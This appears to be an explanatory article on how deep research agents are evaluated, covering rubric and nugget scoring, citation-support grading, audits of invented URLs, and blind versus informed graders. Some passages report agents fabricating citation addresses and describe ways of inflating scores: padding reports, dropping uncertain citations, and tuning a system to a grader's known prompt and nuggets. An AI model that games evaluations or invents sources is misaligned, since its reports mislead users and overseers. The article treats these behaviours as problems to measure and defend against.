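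Reference reports also become outdated as agents improve. DeepResearch Bench grades each report alongside one that Gemini Deep Research wrote in April 2025. The final score is 100 × target / (target + reference), where target is the new report's grade and reference is the Gemini report's grade. A report as good as the reference gets 50. If the reference earned 6 out of 10, a report that earned 8 would get 57, and a perfect one only 62.5. In Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), four systems scored between 50.21 and 55.25. Scores bunch just above 50 once agents have passed the old reference, and the remedy is to replace it and regrade the earlier reports against the new one.

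### Rubrics written by people

Nuggets are facts found in documents, but a reader may also want things that no document would suggest, such as a clear recommendation or, in an answer about a medical treatment, a warning about side effects. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write down such expectations for 101 questions, for a total of 2,593 criteria, between 20 and 43 per question. The project took over 2,800 hours, almost 28 per question.

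One person wrote each question and its criteria, a second reviewed them and sent them back until both were satisfied, and a third made a final check. No language model drafted any of it, because Sharma and colleagues wanted to avoid the anchoring that can happen when people only review a model's draft. Their "experts" had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and worked on subjects they knew, but they weren't specialists in each question's field, so the criteria may be weaker where deep knowledge matters.

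Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5. Weights of 4 and 5 mark mandatory content, smaller ones mark optional content, and negative weights penalise mistakes and irrelevant material. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that apply to the answer, divided by the sum of the positive weights. An invented rubric for the bridge question shows how this works:

| Criterion | Weight | Applies to the answer? | Points |
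|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the cause of the closure | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Gives the current repair cost | 5 | No | 0 |
| Names the fund that is paying | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Explains the diversion for lorries | 2 | No | 0 |
| Digresses about other closed bridges | −3 | Yes | −3 |

The positive weights add up to 16, so the answer scores 6/16, or 37.5%. Without the digression it would score 56%. If it also explained the diversion, it would reach 69% while still omitting the cost, which is mandatory. The share of mandatory criteria that each agent met is therefore worth reporting alongside the total.

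When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the leading agents, including those from Google and OpenAI, scored under 68%. They lost most of their points by missing unstated expectations and reasoning poorly about what they had found. Scores have since risen. In September 2026, LongCat-DeepResearch scored 79.83, against 74.21 for ChatGPT's deep research product, 72.91 for Claude's and 64.92 for Gemini's.

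The scores for each type of criterion are more useful than the total. LongCat scored 79.52 on unstated expectations, nine points above the next system, and 86.97 on the question's explicit requirements. It did worse than ChatGPT and Claude at following instructions (66.27 against 74.47 and 74.22) and slightly worse than Claude on citations. A user who needs a report in a set format might prefer ChatGPT or Claude despite their lower totals.

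### Breadth and depth

Nugget recall and most rubric scores treat the points as a flat list, so an answer that covers every topic briefly and one that covers a single topic in depth could both score 40%. *DRBench Pro*, from October 2026, arranges the points in a tree so that these two answers get different scores.

Its builders chose 48 starting articles on Wikipedia, two for each of 24 subjects, and built a tree from each by following links up to three steps away. Claude Opus 4.8 chose which links to keep, picked three groups of ten branches from each tree to make 144 research tasks, and wrote a question for each task. The agent sees only the question. Every link in a task's branches becomes a criterion, about 306 per task, which the report meets by explaining how the two linked articles are related. For example, one chain of links runs from the roguelike genre of video games to the game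 *Rogue*, then to permadeath (when a character dies, the player starts again), then to "save scumming" (restoring a saved file to undo a death).

A language model judges whether the report covers each relation, and the score x is 1 if it does and 0 if it only partly does or doesn't. The scores then travel up the tree. For a relation with others below it:

Breadth = 0.6x + 0.4 × (average breadth of the relations below)

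Depth = 0.25x + 0.75d × (0.75 + 0.25x)

For a relation at the end of a chain, both equal x. In the second formula, d is a weighted average of the depth scores below, where, from best to worst, each score has twice the weight of the next. The last bracket cuts the credit for deeper facts by a quarter when the report skips the relation that leads to them.

A task's breadth is the plain average over its ten branches. Its depth uses the same halving weights as d, so the best few branches largely determine it. Overall coverage is the geometric mean, √(breadth × depth). A report with breadth 80 and depth 20 gets 40, while one with 50 on both gets 50.

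Suppose a tree for the bridge question has four branches (closure, cost, funding and reopening), each with one main point and two details below it, for a total of 12 criteria. Report A gives the four main points and no details. Report B gives the main point and both details about funding, plus the main point about the closure. Each report meets four of the 12 criteria, so its flat coverage is 33%.

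| | Flat coverage | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 33% | 60% | 25% | 39% |
| Report B | 33% | 40% | 60% | 49% |

Each of Report A's branches has breadth 0.6 and depth 0.25, so those are also its averages. In Report B, funding scores 1 on both measures and the closure scores 0.6 and 0.25. Report B's breadth is (1 + 0.6 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.4. Its depth is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) / 1.875 = 0.6, where 1.875 is the sum of the four weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A councillor who needs an overview would still want Report A, although its overall score is lower.

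Real reports show the same contrast. On a question about the British television mogul Lew Grade, Perplexity Sonar Deep Research had 27% breadth and 55% depth, and Grok 4.5 had 54% breadth and 30% depth. Their overall scores were 39% and 40%. Across all 144 tasks, the two measures put the 16 agents in different orders:

| Agent | Breadth (rank) | Depth (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.1 (1) | 61.9 (1) |
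| Grok 4.5 | 49.1 (2) | 53.7 (5) |
| Qwen3.8 Max, searching saved Wikipedia pages | 46.6 (3) | 50.4 (6) |
| o3 Deep Research | 45.8 (4) | 54.3 (2) |
| GLM 5.2, searching saved Wikipedia pages | 44.6 (5) | 47.1 (10) |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 40.0 (11) | 54.1 (3) |

The depth and breadth rankings differ because an agent that covers a few branches in detail can do well on depth while leaving several others empty, and every empty branch lowers breadth. The agents ranked second to fifth on depth are within 0.7 points of each other, so Grok's drop from second to fifth could easily be chance. Perplexity's eight-place shift is less likely to be.

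Expert ratings give some support to the tree. Three experts rated 72 reports, and within each task the overall score ranked the reports much as the experts did (τ = 0.751). Flat coverage of the same criteria agreed less with the experts' rankings (τ = 0.508).

The list of criteria still depends on its sources and on the model that built it. Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9 overall when it searched a saved copy of Wikipedia and 36.5 with its own web search. *DRBench Pro* attributes the gap to different ways of exploring, but every criterion also comes from Wikipedia, so an agent confined to Wikipedia has less material to search. *DRBench Pro* also rebuilt ten tasks with a different model, Kimi K2.6. Claude Opus 5 still had the highest average score, but its lead over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. A list built by one company's model may favor that company's agents, and rebuilding a sample of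 tasks with another model is an easy way to check.

An evaluator can also apply the same criteria to the pages the agent retrieved. On 24 tasks with seven models, 47% of the criteria that the retrieved material fully covered were not fully covered in the final report. The agents already had this material and dropped it when writing, so better searching wouldn't have recovered those points.

### Long answers

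Coverage scores reward an answer for what it includes, and nugget recall doesn't penalize anything else, so an agent can raise its score by writing more. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), a benchmark with rubrics mined from expert reports, longer reports scored higher with both judge models. Scores rose by 9.2 points per unit of log length with one judge and by 5.7 with the other. If the logarithm is natural, that is about 6 and 4 points per doubling of length.

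That doesn't prove that the judges reward length itself, because a report that covers more has to be longer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) separates the two effects on short answers. For any single question, longer answers tended to score higher, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74 for all six judges. But two models whose answers averaged about 230 and 520 characters had nearly the same average scores, 0.875 and 0.868, so the judges were rewarding the criteria an answer met rather than its length. Those answers were only a few sentences long, however, and a report has far more room for padding.

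In *DRBench Pro*, Perplexity Sonar Deep Research wrote the longest reports, at almost 9,000 words on average, but scored lower than Grok 4.5, which wrote about 1,700. When the researchers told seven models to aim for 1,200 words on 24 tasks, the gap between the best and worst scores narrowed from 17 points to 11. Qwen3.8 Max cut its reports roughly in half and lost 6 points, while Gemma 4 wrote more and gained 2. Length therefore explained some of the original gap, but most of it remained. Two of the models exceeded the target, and GLM 5.2 ranked first with reports of about 1,500 words.

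A word limit is the simplest remedy, and it is what TREC uses. It also changes the test, since choosing what to leave out becomes part of the task. For products that users expect to write long reports, it is better to leave the length free and publish it beside the score, along with one of these checks:

- Divide the number of nuggets covered by the number of sentences, which shows how much a reader has to get through for each useful fact.
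- Compare only reports of similar length. In *RubricAtlas*, the Claude agent came first overall and stayed first after a statistical adjustment for length, but it won only 52% of the length-matched comparisons, against 60% for GLM.
- Pad some reports with irrelevant or repeated text and grade them again. *RubricAtlas* adds 40%. If the score goes up, the grader is rewarding bulk.

Negative criteria help as well, provided that somebody has thought of the right ones in advance.

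### Systems built with knowledge of the scoring method

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, measured how much a system gains when its builders know how the grader works. They used 19 report requests from a 2024 TREC track for which people had written the nuggets without help from a language model. Their system, Crucible, first guesses the nuggets for a question, then extracts sentences that state them from the retrieved documents and assembles a report.

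Crucible did better than comparable systems that other researchers had designed for a different evaluation. When the team used the grader's exact prompt to check citations and discarded every sentence that failed, the citation score rose by 18–20%. Replacing Crucible's guesses at the nuggets with the real ones raised nugget recall by 44–59%. With both changes, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures, including recall and citation support.

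The reports hadn't become nearly perfect. The team read two reports on one topic, one from the basic system and one from the system with inside knowledge, and couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts. They compared only one pair and weren't neutral judges, but a reader should be able to tell when a report deserves a near-perfect score.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Crucible's guesses sometimes matched a real nugget exactly, such as how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, because that is an obvious question about the Roundup lawsuits. Many evaluators now let a language model draft their nuggets, and an agent running on a similar model will tend to produce the same ones.

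Ordinary development can also affect scores, though more mildly. Meituan's team generated training tasks with the same kinds of criteria as ResearchRubrics, including unstated expectations and penalties, and tested changes to LongCat's planning stage on part of the benchmark. This is normal practice and probably improved the system, but it also means that LongCat was trained and tested on this style of grading, which may not be true of the other companies' products. LongCat beat ChatGPT's product by 5.62 points on ResearchRubrics but trailed it by 0.55 on Meituan's in-house benchmark.

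Dietz and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep the nuggets hidden and let developers submit systems to a platform that grades them. They also recommend using more than one grading method, since a system tuned to one may not do well on another. A team that evaluates its own agent can get part of the benefit by having someone outside the development team write the nugget lists for a final set of questions, which the developers never see.

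Dietz describes a prototype tool for writing lists of nuggets, the pieces of content that answers are checked for. The expert reads answers from several systems in random order with the names removed, highlights the passages that matter and sorts them into "must have", "should have" and "avoid". A language model then turns each highlight into a clearly worded nugget. The tool shows which answers each nugget would match, so the expert can reword any that match all or none of them. The expert chooses what is important without suggestions from the model, which makes the list harder to predict for an agent running on a similar model. Dietz doesn't report how long the process takes or whether the resulting scores agree better with people's judgements.

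## Checking whether the citations support the text

Coverage scores count a fact whether or not the page the agent cites contains it. To check the citations, an evaluator splits the answer into sentences or claims, pairs each one with the page it cites, fetches the page, grades how well it supports the text, and combines the grades with a formula. Every step involves a choice, and different reasonable choices can produce very different scores for the same answer. None of these steps tests whether the page itself is right, so a fully supported claim may still be false.

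### Splitting the answer

The sentence is the simplest unit to check. In TREC's 2025 track, systems submitted answers already divided into sentences, each with a list of the passages it cited, so nobody had to split the text into statements afterwards.

However, one sentence can contain several claims. Upadhyay and colleagues print a sample answer about sport in which one sentence says that Black women are underrepresented in field hockey and golf, that Title IX (the US law against sex discrimination in education) has brought more women into sport, and that the law hasn't fully addressed diversity among coaches. If the sentence cited a page that covered only the rise in participation, it would get a grade of "partial", and the grade wouldn't show which claims lacked support.

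Most newer methods therefore split answers into claims. The pipeline in *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large language models, splits the report into sentences, extracts the claims, resolves ambiguous wording and breaks compound claims into simple ones before checking them. For example, "It will cost £40 million, and the Crossings Fund is paying half" becomes "The repair of the Larkfield Bridge will cost £40 million" and "The Crossings Fund is paying half the cost of repairing the Larkfield Bridge".

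The model that splits the text into claims can introduce errors. Suppose the agent wrote that the bridge could reopen in 2027 if the council approves the budget, and the model extracted "The bridge will reopen in 2027". The grader would correctly find no support for that claim, and the agent would lose marks for something it didn't write. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, warn that inaccurate or incomplete claims compromise the fact-checking that follows.

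The model can also miss a claim, which then goes unchecked. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, measured this by having people extract every claim from two randomly chosen reports and comparing their list with the model's. The two reports contained 728 claims. At that rate, 100 reports would contain about 36,000, so evaluators use a model for this step and check its work on a sample.

### Pairing each claim with a citation

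Many claims in a report have no citation directly after them. In the sample answer about sport, 4 of the 13 sentences have no citation. One is the opening summary. Another makes specific factual claims about Title IX, but the next sentence cites a source that may cover both sentences.

The strictest approach is to count only the citations attached to the claim. *DeepResearchGym* (2025), a test environment for deep research agents, uses a prompt to extract each claim with the URLs that explicitly support it, or an empty list if the claim has no source. This suits readers who want to click a link and find the fact, but it penalises reports that put one citation at the end of a paragraph.

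*Thomson* uses a looser rule and checks each claim against every source cited in the same paragraph. It reports that models often cite a source only the first time they make a claim, so it adds a step called claim propagation. If nothing in the paragraph supports or contradicts a claim, the grader checks whether any claim it has already verified implies the new one. A report that cites the inspection report in its second paragraph can then repeat the cause of the closure in its conclusion without losing marks. But if the grader wrongly marks a claim as supported, it can also accept later claims that the first one implies.

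*DEER* sorts claims into six types:

- claims with an explicit citation
- claims that rely on a citation elsewhere in the same section
- claims that rely on a citation in an earlier section
- recaps of what the report has already covered
- statements that need no citation
- claims whose source is unknown

An evaluator who sorts claims this way can report the share with unknown sources separately. That share matters more to a reader than the number of uncited sentences, since many uncited sentences are introductions and recaps.

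### Fetching the page

Evaluators usually fetch cited pages with a tool that converts a web page into plain text. Some pages won't load because they are behind a paywall, block automated visitors or no longer exist. Suppose an answer has 100 citations, of which 70 support the text, 12 don't, and 18 point to pages that won't load. The answer scores 70% if the evaluator counts those 18 as failures and about 85% if the evaluator leaves them out. It is sensible to publish both scores and the number of citations whose pages wouldn't load.

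*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that compares research reports with one another, gives its grader a separate label, "insufficient material", and instructs it not to count a failed download as a contradiction. The grader also may not use search snippets as evidence or fill gaps from its own memory. Tables and formulas in PDF files need extra care because conversion to text can scramble them. The grader can't rely on an unverified converted table alone to confirm an exact calculation.

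An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by saving every page the agent opens during the run. The grader then checks the text the agent read, even if the page has since changed.

A page may also be too long for the grader, or too expensive to include for every claim. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how agents revise their reports, cut costs by having a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, summarise each page first. A summary of a 200-page inspection report could easily leave out the one line that gives the month of the closure, and the grader would then fail a good citation. Regrading a sample of the failed claims against the full pages would show how often this happens. TREC avoids the problem because its systems cite short passages from a fixed collection instead of whole pages.

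### Grading the support

TREC grades a citation as full support if the passage backs everything in the sentence, partial support if it backs only some of it, and no support if the passage is irrelevant. Upadhyay and colleagues illustrate these grades with a passage about college sport that covers scholarships, big business and Jackie Robinson's entry into baseball. A sentence about Robinson breaking racial barriers gets partial support because the passage doesn't back its claim that racial inequality remains a critical concern. A sentence about COVID-19 disrupting training gets no support. A broad sentence listing pay, inclusion, culture and business as parts of sport's impact gets full support, so vague sentences are easier to support than specific ones.

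A cited page can fail to support a claim because it doesn't address the claim or because it contradicts it. If the answer puts the repair cost at £40 million, a page that doesn't mention the cost is a less serious problem than one that gives £62 million, which shows that the agent misread or ignored the page. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* labels the first case "insufficient" and the second "contradicted".

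*CompareDR* also grades the citation separately from the fact. The citation's grade depends only on the pages that the report originally cited for the claim, while the fact's grade can draw on all the evidence. The funding sentence that cites the traffic page would therefore pass on fact and fail on citation.

Methods differ most on claims with several citations. Suppose an answer states that the repair will cost £62 million and that the Crossings Fund is paying half. It cites, in order, the council minutes (which give only the cost), the award list (only the fund's share) and the traffic page (neither).

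TREC grades only the first citation, to save assessors' time. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), a framework for grading such reports, compares the claim with each cited page separately and gives 1 for full support, 0 for partial and −1 for none. *Wyvern* (2026) is a system that writes illustrated reports. Its evaluation method joins all the cited pages and checks whether together they support the claim. It then counts a citation as useful if the page supports the claim alone, or if removing the page would leave the claim unsupported.

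| Method | What the grader checks | Result for the bridge claim |
|---|---|---|
| TREC 2025 | The council minutes only | Partial support |
| *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* | Each page separately | No page gives full support |
| *Wyvern* | All three pages together, then what each adds | Full support, with two of three citations useful |

The third result is closest to what a careful reader would conclude, but it depends on how the evaluator split the answer into claims. If the evaluator counts the cost and the fund's share as two claims and assigns all three citations to each, there are six claim-citation pairs to check and only two are useful. The share of useful citations falls from 67% to 33%, although the text is the same.

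Under TREC's rule, an agent that puts its best source first can also add any number of irrelevant ones after it without lowering its score.

### Citation precision and recall

Once the citations are graded, TREC calculates weighted precision, which measures how many of the citations support the text, and weighted recall, which measures how much of the answer those citations cover. Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0.

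Weighted precision = sum of the grades / number of citations graded

Weighted recall = sum of the grades / number of sentences in the answer

Suppose an answer has these three sentences:

1. "The Larkfield Bridge closed in March 2024 because its cables had corroded." It cites a newspaper article that gives the month but not the cause, so the grade is 0.5.
2. "The Crossings Fund is paying half the cost of the repair." It cites the fund's award list, so the grade is 1.
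3. "The repair will cost £62 million." It has no citation, which TREC treats as no support.

Precision is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. Recall is (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. The agent can change both scores in several ways:

| Change to the answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Remove the newspaper citation and keep the sentence | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Cite the inspection report instead of the newspaper | 1.00 | 0.67 |
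| Delete the sentences about the closure and the cost | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Removing the newspaper citation gives the answer perfect precision but leaves the reader with fewer sources to check. On precision alone, an agent that cites only when it is certain will therefore look more reliable than one that tries to document everything. The problem shows up in recall, which falls to 0.33. But an agent can also get perfect recall by deleting every sentence it can't support, and only a coverage score will show what is missing, so an evaluator needs to measure precision, recall and coverage.

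Recall can't reach 1 when some sentences have no citation. The sample answer about sport could score at most 9/13, or 69%, even with perfect citations. This penalty is fair for the uncited sentence about Title IX but not for the opening summary. For long reports with many introductions and recaps, it makes sense to leave sentences that need no source out of the calculation.

Other papers use different names for nearly the same pair of measures. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, "citation faithfulness" is the share of claims with at least one citation that are supported, and "claim groundedness" is the share of all claims that are supported. *Thomson* uses "factuality" for how far a report's citations support its claims, but the term can easily be misread as meaning whether the claims are true.

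### FACT, the citation measure in DeepResearch Bench

DeepResearch Bench scores citations with FACT, short for Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness, which Yu and colleagues were still using in October 2026. A language model extracts each statement from the report and the URL it cites. If several statements cite the same URL for exactly the same fact, the model keeps one of them. FACT then fetches each cited page, and the model judges, yes or no, whether the page supports the statement. Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for these steps because checking so many pages with a larger model would cost more.

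FACT measures citation accuracy, which is the share of statement–address pairs with support, and effective citations, which is the average number of supported pairs per report. The table shows both for five of the 16 systems that Du and colleagues tested in 2025. The figures for unsupported citations per report are rough calculations from these two measures, and the last column is the benchmark's separate score for report quality.

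| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations | Unsupported citations | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 9.8 | 0.6 | 28.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 87.8% | 4.4 | 0.6 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | 25 | 48.9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | 12 | 47.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest citation accuracy of all 16 systems but the lowest report quality. Gemini's product had the most effective citations and the best reports, but about 25 citations in each report didn't support the text. A reader who will check every source might prefer Gemini's report for its 111 effective citations, while one who will paste the report into a briefing without checking it might prefer Perplexity's.

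Counting supported citations rewards length and repetition. FACT removes duplicate citations only when they share a URL, so an agent that cites five newspapers for the month of the closure gets five effective citations for one fact. A report with many trivial, well-sourced facts can also score higher than a shorter one with the facts the user needed.

FACT has no equivalent of recall, because it extracts only statements that have a citation. If an agent stops citing the claims it is unsure of, its accuracy rises and its count of effective citations stays the same, because those citations would have failed anyway.

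### Dead links and invented ones

A citation can also fail because the page never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the URLs in reports that ten models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for DeepResearch Bench (DRBench). They report 53,090 URLs in total, but the counts for the ten models add up to 23,269, so the larger figure probably includes models they left out of the analysis.

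Their April 2026 audit distinguishes dead links from invented ones as follows:

1. Request the address, with settings that imitate an ordinary browser.
2. Treat it as not opening if the server returns an error, the connection fails or the request times out. The exception is error 403, which usually means that the site is blocking automated visitors.
3. Look up every address that didn't open in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old copies of web pages.
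4. If the archive holds a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is dead. If it holds none, count the address as invented.

Between 5% and 18% of each model's addresses didn't open, and between 3% and 13% were invented:

| System | Addresses | Didn't open | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
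| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their addresses, against 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses and most of the invented ones, while OpenAI's agent invented addresses at a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search. The audit shows that one agent invented a lot of addresses in 2025, but it is weak evidence about deep research agents in general.

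Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent combining material from many pages may blend their URLs into plausible new ones, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. They couldn't test either idea because they couldn't see how the products work.

The paper describes its rates of invented links as lower bounds, which is doubtful. A real page that the Wayback Machine never copied counts as invented if it later disappears, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. Of 600 addresses with ambiguous errors that were opened in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked, so some of the addresses that "didn't open" were probably fine. Other errors make the rates too low. For example, some sites send every unknown address to a page that loads normally, which makes an invented link look real. The figures are reasonable estimates, but the true rates could be higher or lower.

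Bad links may partly explain why Gemini's and OpenAI's agents had lower FACT accuracy than Perplexity, a gap that Du and colleagues took as a sign that Perplexity recalls the content of retrieved pages better. In the audit, 18.5% of the addresses from Gemini's agent didn't open, and FACT found 18.6% of its citations unsupported, so bad links may account for much of its shortfall. The close match could be a coincidence, since FACT counts statement–address pairs, the audit counts addresses, and some pages may have disappeared between the two tests. For OpenAI's agent, bad links could explain at most about half of the 22% of citations that failed.

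The rates also vary by subject. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from 32 academic and professional fields, 5.4% of addresses in business answers didn't open, compared with 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate in healthcare and medicine was 17.4%. Blocking also complicates these results, because Reddit limits automated checks and its pages made up 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations. Rao and colleagues checked some by hand and counted all the Reddit pages as live, which gave GPT-5.1 a failure rate of 8.5%. Counting them all as failures would have raised it to 26.7%.

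These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Turner (2026) writes in *Agent Skill*, a blog post about a citation checker he built, that models fabricate references much less often than they used to. He gives no rate, so an evaluator should still measure how often it happens.

Agents can also check their own links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which applies much the same test, and let them correct their answers. The share of addresses that failed the test fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5-nano also used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, in some cases for up to 14 rounds. Between 10% and 20% of addresses stayed unclassified because of paywalls, blocking and unclear errors.

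A link that opens may still lead to the wrong page. An agent with a link-checking tool could replace an invented address with any live page on the same subject, so the evaluator still has to check whether the cited page supports the text. Testing the links first saves money because a script can do it without a language model.

### ClaimProbe and the errors that rubrics miss

A rubric criterion such as "gives the current repair cost" can be met by a sentence with a bad citation or none. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, tested how much this matters with ClaimProbe, an audit published in August that splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It has four measures:

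- Hallucination concerns claims with no basis in the evidence, such as a reopening date that appears on none of the pages.
- Misattribution concerns claims credited to the wrong source, such as the Crossings Fund's share with a citation to the traffic page.
- Citation hygiene concerns whether the citations themselves are in good order.
- Necessary-fact recall measures how many of the facts that the answer needs, and that the agent had retrieved, reach the report.

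Wu found that strong deep research systems can omit key evidence and misattribute claims while their rubric scores stay stable. A team that tracks only rubric scores could therefore release a version with worse citations without noticing.

To measure misattribution, the grader has to compare a claim with pages that the sentence didn't cite. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, do this with two grids, one for which sources each statement cites and one for which sources support it. For the bridge answer, the grids might look like this when combined:

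| Statement | Cites | Pages that support it | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroded cables caused the closure | Inspection report | Inspection report | Sound |
| The Crossings Fund is paying half | Traffic page | Award list | Wrong source |
| The bridge will reopen in May | Newspaper article | None | No evidence |

FACT would fail both of the last two statements without distinguishing between them, even though the funding statement needs only a different link and the reopening date has to be removed.

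When several agents work on one report, it also helps to know which one made a mistake. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare each sentence of a report with the planner's plan, the researchers' notes and a list of the web addresses the agents verified. Better writing won't prevent an error that is already in a note, but if the note is right and the report is wrong, the writer introduced the error. Each note numbers its sources separately, so source 3 in one may be source 8 in another, and the annotators' instructions warn against mixing them up.

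Wu also built ClaimWriter, a replacement for the writing step. It extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline based on the user's question, and drafts each section from claims that stay linked to their sources. Wu put it into three existing deep research systems and changed nothing else. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, necessary-fact recall rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, and overall report quality stayed about the same. Since the searching hadn't changed, many of the original errors must have come from the writing step. The agents tested in *DRBench Pro* also dropped much of what they had retrieved when they wrote their reports.

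When a source changed, ClaimWriter included the new fact in the revised report more often than the other methods Wu tested, and it was more cost-effective. If the council raises its estimate from £40 million to £62 million, ClaimWriter can find the sentences linked to the old figure and rewrite only those.

A weakness of Wu's results is that the same research produced both the audit and the writer that does well on it. ClaimWriter assembles reports from source-linked claims, and ClaimProbe grades reports by splitting them into claims and looking for their sources. The improvement is probably real, since keeping track of sources should prevent misattribution, but it might be smaller under a citation check that someone else designed.

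## What the grader is shown

A user asked a retrieval-augmented system what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $500, but it answered that they didn't give enough information to determine the cost. Kumar and colleagues gave a grader this answer without the passages and asked three times whether it contained an error. The grader found none. The answer was fluent and cautious, and declining to guess would have been right if the information had been missing. When the same grader also had the passages, it flagged the answer as wrong.

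Suppose another user got exactly the same answer from passages that really didn't mention the cost. That answer would be correct. A grader that reads only the answer has the same input in both cases, so any verdict it gives will be wrong in one of them, even with a larger model or a better prompt.

Let *w* be the source material the answer had to be consistent with, *y* the answer, and *a*(*y*, *w*) equal 1 if the answer is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. An informed grader's verdict is *J*(*y*, *w*), and a blind grader's is *J*(*y*), based on the answer alone. For the two users, *a*(*y*, *w*₁) = 0 and *a*(*y*, *w*₂) = 1, but *J*(*y*) is the same. If the two cases are equally common, a blind grader will be right half the time on average, however good it is. Under the data-processing inequality, a more general result from information theory, processing a signal can't add information that the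 signal didn't carry.

A blind grader can do better than this in practice, because it can check the answer against facts learned in training. But people mostly use deep research agents for recent or obscure facts, and the models' scores without search on LiveBrowseComp showed that memory is least useful for those.

### Blind and informed graders compared

Kumar and colleagues measured how much the source adds on seven public datasets by running the same grader model, prompt and scoring with and without the source. They repeated the main comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17.

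The cleanest test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people labelled whether a document supports each claim. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims the grader flags and the share of supported claims it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Test | Measure | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from 11 datasets (three graders) | Balanced accuracy | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
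| Retrieval-augmented answers (three graders) | F1 for finding marked errors | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| News summaries (one grader) | Balanced accuracy | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Dialogue (one grader) | Balanced accuracy | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| Summaries of long documents (one grader) | Balanced accuracy | 0.689 | 0.700 |

On the 1,100 claims, switching graders changed the score by at most 0.022 when they did not see the source document, while showing them the document changed it by about 0.2. The worst grader with the document did far better than the best grader without it. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on supplying the source to a cheap grader before paying for a better one.

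Blind graders also raise many false alarms. On the news summaries, the blind grader caught 93% of the sentences with errors, but only because it flagged nearly every sentence, including 80% of the correct ones. When given the article, the grader flagged 31% of the correct sentences. Asking the blind grader to look for contradictions within the answer cut false alarms by about two thirds, but it also reduced the share of errors found from 65% to 30%, because a wrong answer is often consistent with itself.

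The last two rows of the table matter for deep research, where the source material is long. In those rows the source barely helped the grader, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that it was too long for the grader to use. In translation out of English, adding the source text even lowered the grader's score by 7 to 11 points.

These results need some caution. The authors work for a company, Hosho. Before running the experiments, they wrote down 83 predictions, each with a numerical threshold. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold and another 18 went in the opposite direction from the prediction. Most of the failures were numerical predictions from the paper's theory, which treats a grader as a kind of control system. The gap between blind and informed graders held up repeatedly. The predictions are in a private repository, so outsiders can't check when they were written.

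One of the headline gains also depends on the method for matching the grader's complaints to the errors that people had marked. When a small language model did the matching, showing the grader the source raised the share of errors found by 26 points. With a strict comparison of quoted text, showing the source lowered the share by 3 points, because a blind grader that quotes most of the answer gets credit for nearly every error. The first two rows of the table don't depend on the matching, so they are better evidence.

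### Reference answers

Many evaluators already have a reference answer for each question, and it is much shorter than the source. Kumar and colleagues tested whether it can replace the source. They used news summaries, where many summaries are acceptable, and short questions with one correct answer each.

| The grader also receives | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 0.645 |
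| A reference answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| The source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

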